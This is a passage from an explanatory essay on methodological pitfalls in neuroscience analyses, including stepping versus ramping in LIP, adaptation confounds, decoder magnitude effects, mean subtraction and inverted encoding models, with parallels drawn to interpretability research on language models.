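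Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"* that the comparison was unfair. In the stepping model, the jump could occur at any time in the trial, while every ramp had to start at the same time. The monkey's accuracy didn't improve with longer viewing, which suggests it used only part of the 500 to 1,000 milliseconds available. Shadlen and colleagues estimated that it gathered evidence for between 70 and 310 milliseconds. A ramp that short, starting at a different time on each trial, looks much like a step.

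They also cited experiments in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each of which counted for or against a choice. LIP neurons changed their rates several times in a trial, by amounts that depended on the shape. If each neuron jumped only once, later shapes should have had less effect on the average rate, because more neurons would already have jumped, but later shapes had no less effect than earlier ones.

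Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* that these points went beyond their claim, which was only that stepping described most of the recorded neurons better than this standard ramping model.

In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) then improved the ramping model by giving it a baseline above zero and letting the firing rate level off at high values. The new model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model did. For many neurons, however, its random walk was so variable that it was hard to distinguish from a jump. With these settings, the two models made similar predictions, even though they had seemed to describe different kinds of code.

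Recording many neurons at once removes the need to average over trials. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 LIP neurons simultaneously and combined their activity into a weighted sum. On single trials this sum wandered up and down, and its variance grew with time as it would in a random walk. The sum also predicted the monkey's choice and reaction time, and its value at 550 milliseconds accounted for much of the predictive power of earlier values. This is good evidence that the population accumulates evidence gradually, but weaker evidence that single neurons do, because many neurons that each jump once, at different times, would also add up to a nearly gradual signal. Latimer and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2015.

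The accumulated evidence may not always take this one-dimensional form. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to signal first that they had decided and later what they had decided. As the title indicates, the decision in this task involved separate representations that worked together.

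A single population can also contain both ramping and stepping neurons. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, recorded from the frontal cortex and striatum of rats that listened to clicks on both sides and chose the side with more. At first the clicks drove the population's activity along one direction. Later the activity moved in a nearly perpendicular direction, and the clicks had little effect on it. A simplified model of this change reproduced both kinds of neuron.

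The researchers used the model to estimate when the rat decided on each trial, then checked the estimates against behaviour. Only clicks before the estimated moment affected the choice. This check matters because any method that looks for a jump will find one, even in a noisy ramp.

Researchers who study artificial networks also average activations, though over texts rather than trials. For example, the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku is made of averages, so it is worth plotting single activation vectors to see whether they spread along the curve or cluster at a few points on it.

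### Adaptation that imitates a distance code

Some brain areas respond more strongly to faces or voices that are far from the average one. The cause may be a magnitude code for distinctiveness, or it may be adaptation, which weakens a neuron's response to a stimulus that resembles the previous one. Kahn and Aguirre (2012) showed in *Confounding of norm-based and adaptation effects in brain responses* that each effect can be mistaken for the other.

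Suppose an experiment shows five faces, at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on one axis, in random order without immediate repeats. The average distance from a face to the other four is 1.5 for the middle face, 1.75 for its neighbours and 2.5 for the two at the ends. A neuron that responds only to how much each face differs from the one before will therefore respond most, on average, to the faces at the ends, and will seem to encode distance from the average face.

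The reverse mistake is also possible. Suppose the response depends only on a face's distance from the middle, with no adaptation. Two faces can be four units apart only if both are at the ends, so the second face in such a pair always produces a response of 2. For pairs one unit apart, the average response to the second face is 1. Responses therefore seem to recover from adaptation as the faces become less alike. Kahn and Aguirre simulated brain scans with only one of the two effects present and found false evidence for the other, whichever effect they simulated.

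Davidenko, Remus and Grill-Spector (2012), in *Face-Likeness and Image Variability Drive Responses in Human Face-Selective Ventral Regions*, found a case where this problem reversed the result. They made silhouettes of faces in profile and distorted them by up to 12 standard deviations from the average profile. People in a brain scanner saw one silhouette per second in 12-second blocks, and all the silhouettes in a block were the same distance from the average. Observers judged the more distorted silhouettes to look less like faces, but face-selective areas responded more to them. In one area of the right hemisphere, the response had a correlation of −0.91 with how face-like the silhouettes looked.

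Areas that respond to objects in general showed the same pattern, which suggested a cause unrelated to faces. Silhouettes far from the average in many directions differ more from one another than silhouettes close to it. The average difference within a block rose from 3.2 to 17.3 units as distance from the average increased, so the blocks of face-like silhouettes, which varied least, probably caused the most adaptation.

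In a second experiment, the researchers kept the variety within each block at 3.2 units by moving the silhouettes away from the average mainly along one axis. The correlation in the same face-selective area changed to +0.83, and the object areas no longer showed a significant effect. Across both experiments, variety had about twice the weight of face-likeness in predicting that area's response. But the result doesn't refute a distance code for ordinary faces, because the most distorted silhouettes lay far outside the range of real faces. An area could respond more to distinctive faces than to average ones and still respond less to shapes that hardly look like faces.

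*Norm-Based Coding of Voice Identity in Human Auditory Cortex* (2013) shows how to separate the two effects. Latinus, McAleer and colleagues described each voice by its pitch, the regularity of its sound, and a measure related to the size of the speaker's vocal tract. They blended 32 male voices into a male prototype and 32 female voices into a female one. Voice-sensitive areas responded more to voices further from the prototype of the same sex, with a correlation of up to 0.47 between distance and response.

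To test for adaptation, the researchers also measured each voice's distance from the previous voice, from the centre of all voices in the block, and from the centre of all voices in the experiment. None of these distances predicted the response better than distance from the prototype did at any point in the voice-sensitive areas. The researchers could make this comparison because the prototypes did not lie at the centre of the set. Blending smooths out irregularities, so the prototypes were more regular than almost any real voice.

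In a further experiment, they moved 32 voices halfway towards the prototype or the same amount away from it, while keeping the average difference between successive voices equal. The voices moved away produced stronger responses, which rules out the simplest explanation by adaptation. However, nearly all real voices are less regular than the prototype, so moving a voice away from it usually makes the voice rougher. The stronger responses could therefore come from an area that encodes roughness as position along an axis, rather than distance from the prototype. Real voices have pitches both above and below the prototype's, so a test that varied only pitch would separate the two explanations.

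An artificial network with fixed weights doesn't adapt between separate inputs, but earlier text can change a language model's response to a later word. Researchers looking for a distance code should therefore present each item in the same context, and check that the result doesn't depend on which other items they used to calculate the centre.

### Overall signal strength in brain-imaging decoders

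A brain scanner measures activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. Researchers can compare an area's average activity between conditions, or they can train a decoder, usually a linear probe, to distinguish the conditions using the individual voxel values. *Neural correlates of kinematic features of passive finger movement* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that decoders pick up differences in the spatial pattern of activity even when the average is the same. But a decoder can also use a difference in overall strength, so its success doesn't prove that the spatial patterns differ.

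Suppose three voxels respond with (1, 2, 3) in an easy task and (2, 4, 6) in a hard one. The pattern is the same but twice as large, perhaps because the hard task takes longer or needs more attention. A linear decoder separates the two perfectly. Subtracting each response's average doesn't remove the difference, because it leaves (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2), which are just as easy to separate. Scaling both responses to the same length makes them identical.

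Differences between people can hide the effect of difficulty. Suppose one person finds task A harder and another finds task B harder. The first person's brain area has an average response of 12 to A and 10 to B, and the second person's has 10 to A and 12 to B. Over both people, the average is 11 for each task, so comparing the averages shows no difference. But a decoder trained separately on each person can distinguish the tasks in both, because its accuracy doesn't depend on which task produced the stronger response. A researcher who combined the decoders' scores would report a pattern that averages can't detect, even though the decoders were using only the difference in difficulty.

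One fix is to include reaction time and overall signal in the analysis and check whether the decoder still works. Another is to check whether the decoder's weights rely on overall strength. *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences* (2025) shows an example area of the prefrontal cortex where most of the noise, meaning the variation between trials of the same task, lay along a single dimension. The weights for a simple average lined up closely with that dimension, while the decoder's weights lined up with it less than with any other. The decoder's success in that area was therefore unlikely to come from overall strength.

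The equivalent check in an artificial network is to compare a probe that uses only the vector's length with one that uses only its direction. Researchers who combine results from several networks should also check whether longer vectors correspond to the same value of the variable in each network.

### Mean removal and distance measures

Researchers often compare brain responses in pairs to find which conditions produce similar responses. The result can depend on how they measure similarity. For example, three responses might be A = (1, 2, 3), B = (2, 4, 6) and C = (3, 2, 1). Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Correlation distance uses the same formula after subtracting each response's own average.

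| Measure | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (straight-line) distance | 3.74 | 2.83 | C |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0.29 | B |
| Correlation distance | 0 | 2 | B |

B has the same direction as A but twice the length. Only Euclidean distance is affected by this difference, so the other two measures would not detect a length code.

Many researchers also subtract the mean pattern, which is each voxel's average over all conditions. This is meant to remove activity that all conditions share, but it can turn a difference in magnitude into a difference in direction. Suppose a weak stimulus produces the pattern (2, 2) and a strong one produces (4, 4). These patterns differ only in magnitude, so their cosine similarity is 1. Subtracting the mean pattern, (3, 3), leaves (−1, −1) and (1, 1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine similarity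 of −1.

Subtracting the mean can also create differences in magnitude that the original responses didn't have. The responses (3, 0), (2.12, 2.12) and (0, 3) all have length 3 and differ only in direction. After subtracting their mean, about (1.71, 1.71), the first and last have length 2.14 and the middle one has length 0.59. A researcher who measured only these new lengths might conclude that the area responds weakly to typical stimuli and strongly to unusual ones.

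Both effects depend on which conditions the experiment includes. Adding a fourth condition would change the mean pattern and therefore the apparent similarity of the first three. Euclidean distance avoids this problem because subtracting the same pattern from two responses leaves the difference between them unchanged.

But noise inflates Euclidean distances. Two conditions with identical true responses will still differ in any one measurement. With 100 voxels and independent noise of variance 1 in each, the squared distance between them averages 200. A noisy condition will therefore seem further from the others than a clean one. To correct for this, researchers can measure every response twice and calculate

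(*a*₁ − *b*₁)·(*a*₂ − *b*₂)

where *a*₁ and *b*₁ come from the first set of measurements and *a*₂ and *b*₂ from the second. If the noise in the two sets is independent, it cancels on average, and identical conditions have an expected distance of zero.

Activation vectors in a language model often share a large common component, so AI researchers also subtract the mean. They should report vector lengths before subtracting it, and check whether a supposed magnitude or direction effect appears both with and without the subtraction.

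### Reconstructions that depend on the analyst's model

Some brain-imaging studies go further than decoding and reconstruct a whole response curve. In an inverted encoding model, the researcher assumes that an area contains several channels, each of which prefers one value of a variable, such as the angle of a line. The researcher also chooses the shape of each channel's response. The model treats the voxels' responses *B* as weighted sums of the channels' responses *C*:

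*B* = *WC*

The researcher estimates the weights *W* from one part of the data, where the stimuli are known, then inverts the equation to get the channels' responses in the rest. These responses usually form a curve that peaks near the true angle, and researchers can mistake the curve's width for the precision of the neurons.

The curve's shape comes from the researcher's assumptions about the channels. Suppose there are two stimuli and two channels. One researcher assumes that the channels respond with (1, 0) to the first stimulus and (0, 1) to the second. Another assumes broader channels that respond with (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Given the same new brain activity from the first stimulus, the first researcher recovers (1, 0) and the second recovers (1, 0.5).

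This holds for any invertible matrix *A*. If a researcher replaces the assumed responses *C* by *AC*, the estimated weights become *WA*⁻¹, and the product is unchanged:

(*WA*⁻¹)(*AC*) = *WC*

Both models therefore fit the data equally well, and the second model's reconstruction is the first's multiplied by *A*. With a suitable *A*, the second reconstruction could even have two peaks.

Noise affects the curve as well. Take a single channel with true weights *w*, and suppose the estimated weights are *w* + *e*, where the error *e* is at right angles to *w*. If the channel's true response is *c*, the model recovers

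*c*‖*w*‖² / (‖*w*‖² + ‖*e*‖²)

When the error has the same length as the true weights, the recovered response is only half of *c*. If a person pays more attention in one condition and the data become less noisy, the reconstructed curve will be taller even if no neuron has changed its preferences.

A reasonable defence of the method is that it measures how much information a whole population carries and should not be used to infer the tuning of single neurons. On this view, researchers can still compare conditions if they use the same fixed model for all of them, but a difference in the curves may come from noise alone.

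AI researchers face the same problem when they choose the shape that a probe should produce. Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to place weekdays on a circle, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a linear map can usually send seven clusters to any seven points. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe with the days in a shuffled order around the circle and seeing whether it places new examples less accurately.

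### Decoding without evidence of use

Decoding a variable from a brain area shows only that the information is available to the researcher, but researchers often say it shows that the area represents the variable. The retina's response to a photograph contains the information needed to tell whether the photograph shows a face, since the rest of the visual system has no other source. That doesn't mean the retina represents faces, or that any later area reads this information directly from it.

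Even when a decoder finds a signal that matters, its label and its weights can be misleading. Steinemann and colleagues trained one decoder to predict which target a monkey would choose and another to predict when it would move its eyes. They trained the second only on the timing of leftward choices, but it predicted the choice almost as well as the first. Both had found roughly the same signal, the accumulated evidence, which affects both choice and timing. Someone who had trained only the second decoder might have concluded that the brain area they recorded from encodes time.

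The weights were also a poor guide to which neurons matter. In each recording, between 9% and 21% of the neurons responded to the location of the target on the side opposite the recording site. The average activity of these neurons predicted choices and reaction times nearly as well as signals that used the whole population. Such neurons also provide LIP's main output to the areas that control eye movements. But Steinemann and colleagues could hardly identify them by their weights, because a decoder gives weight to any neuron that improves its prediction, including neurons that only correlate with the important ones or help cancel their noise.

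An area is more likely to contribute to a monkey's choice if its activity predicts the choice among trials with identical evidence than if its activity only reflects the stimulus. Steinemann and colleagues predicted choices from activity after accounting for the strength and direction of the motion. This is still a correlation, since the area could receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere. Luo and colleagues had further evidence, because experiments had shown that rats need several of the recorded areas to do the task, but those experiments do not show that the rat uses the particular signal a decoder reads from the areas.

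For artificial networks, researchers can run the missing test by intervening on the decoded variable itself.

### Equally important features with unequal variance

Researchers can't check measurements of a brain against its true computation, which nobody knows, but they can do this for an artificial network trained on a simple enough task. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) used such networks to test whether features that matter equally also look equally important in the activations.

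In one experiment, a four-layer network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and was trained to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The two features were statistically independent, and the trained network reported both perfectly on new data.

The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the layer before the outputs each feature explained. They predicted each unit's activation from the feature's value and calculated the share of total variance these predictions captured. The easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. The hard feature appeared only in later components.

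The order of learning explained part of the difference. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. Its share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones tended to take up more variance. These biases appeared in many kinds of network, although some combinations of design, training method and task weakened or reversed them.

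Such a difference can mislead comparisons between networks. Suppose a layer represents the easy feature as −3 or +3 on one axis and the hard feature as −1 or +1 on another. Without noise, both features are equally easy to read, but the easy one accounts for 90% of the variance and the hard one for 10%. We could compare this network with one that represents only the easy feature and another that represents only the hard feature by correlating the squared distances between their representations of the inputs, as a representational similarity analysis might. The correlation would be 0.995 with the easy-only network and −0.41 with the hard-only network, so the first network would appear to compute only the easy feature. A comparison between a network and a brain could go wrong in the same way.

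The measure of variance can also miss magnitude codes, because it predicts activations from a feature's value. For a yes-or-no feature, it counts only the difference between the two class means. A feature stored on a single axis as ±3 for yes and ±1 for no would score zero if both signs were equally common, because both means would be zero. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment above by measuring the layer just before the outputs. Each output depends on a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so a feature that the network outputs without error must have different class means there. In earlier layers, a feature could be essential and still explain none of the variance by this measure.

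The matching check is to remove each feature from the activations and measure how the output changes. In the example with two axes, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilt only the easy feature would explain 90% of the variance, but a network running on its reconstruction would get the hard feature right only half the time.
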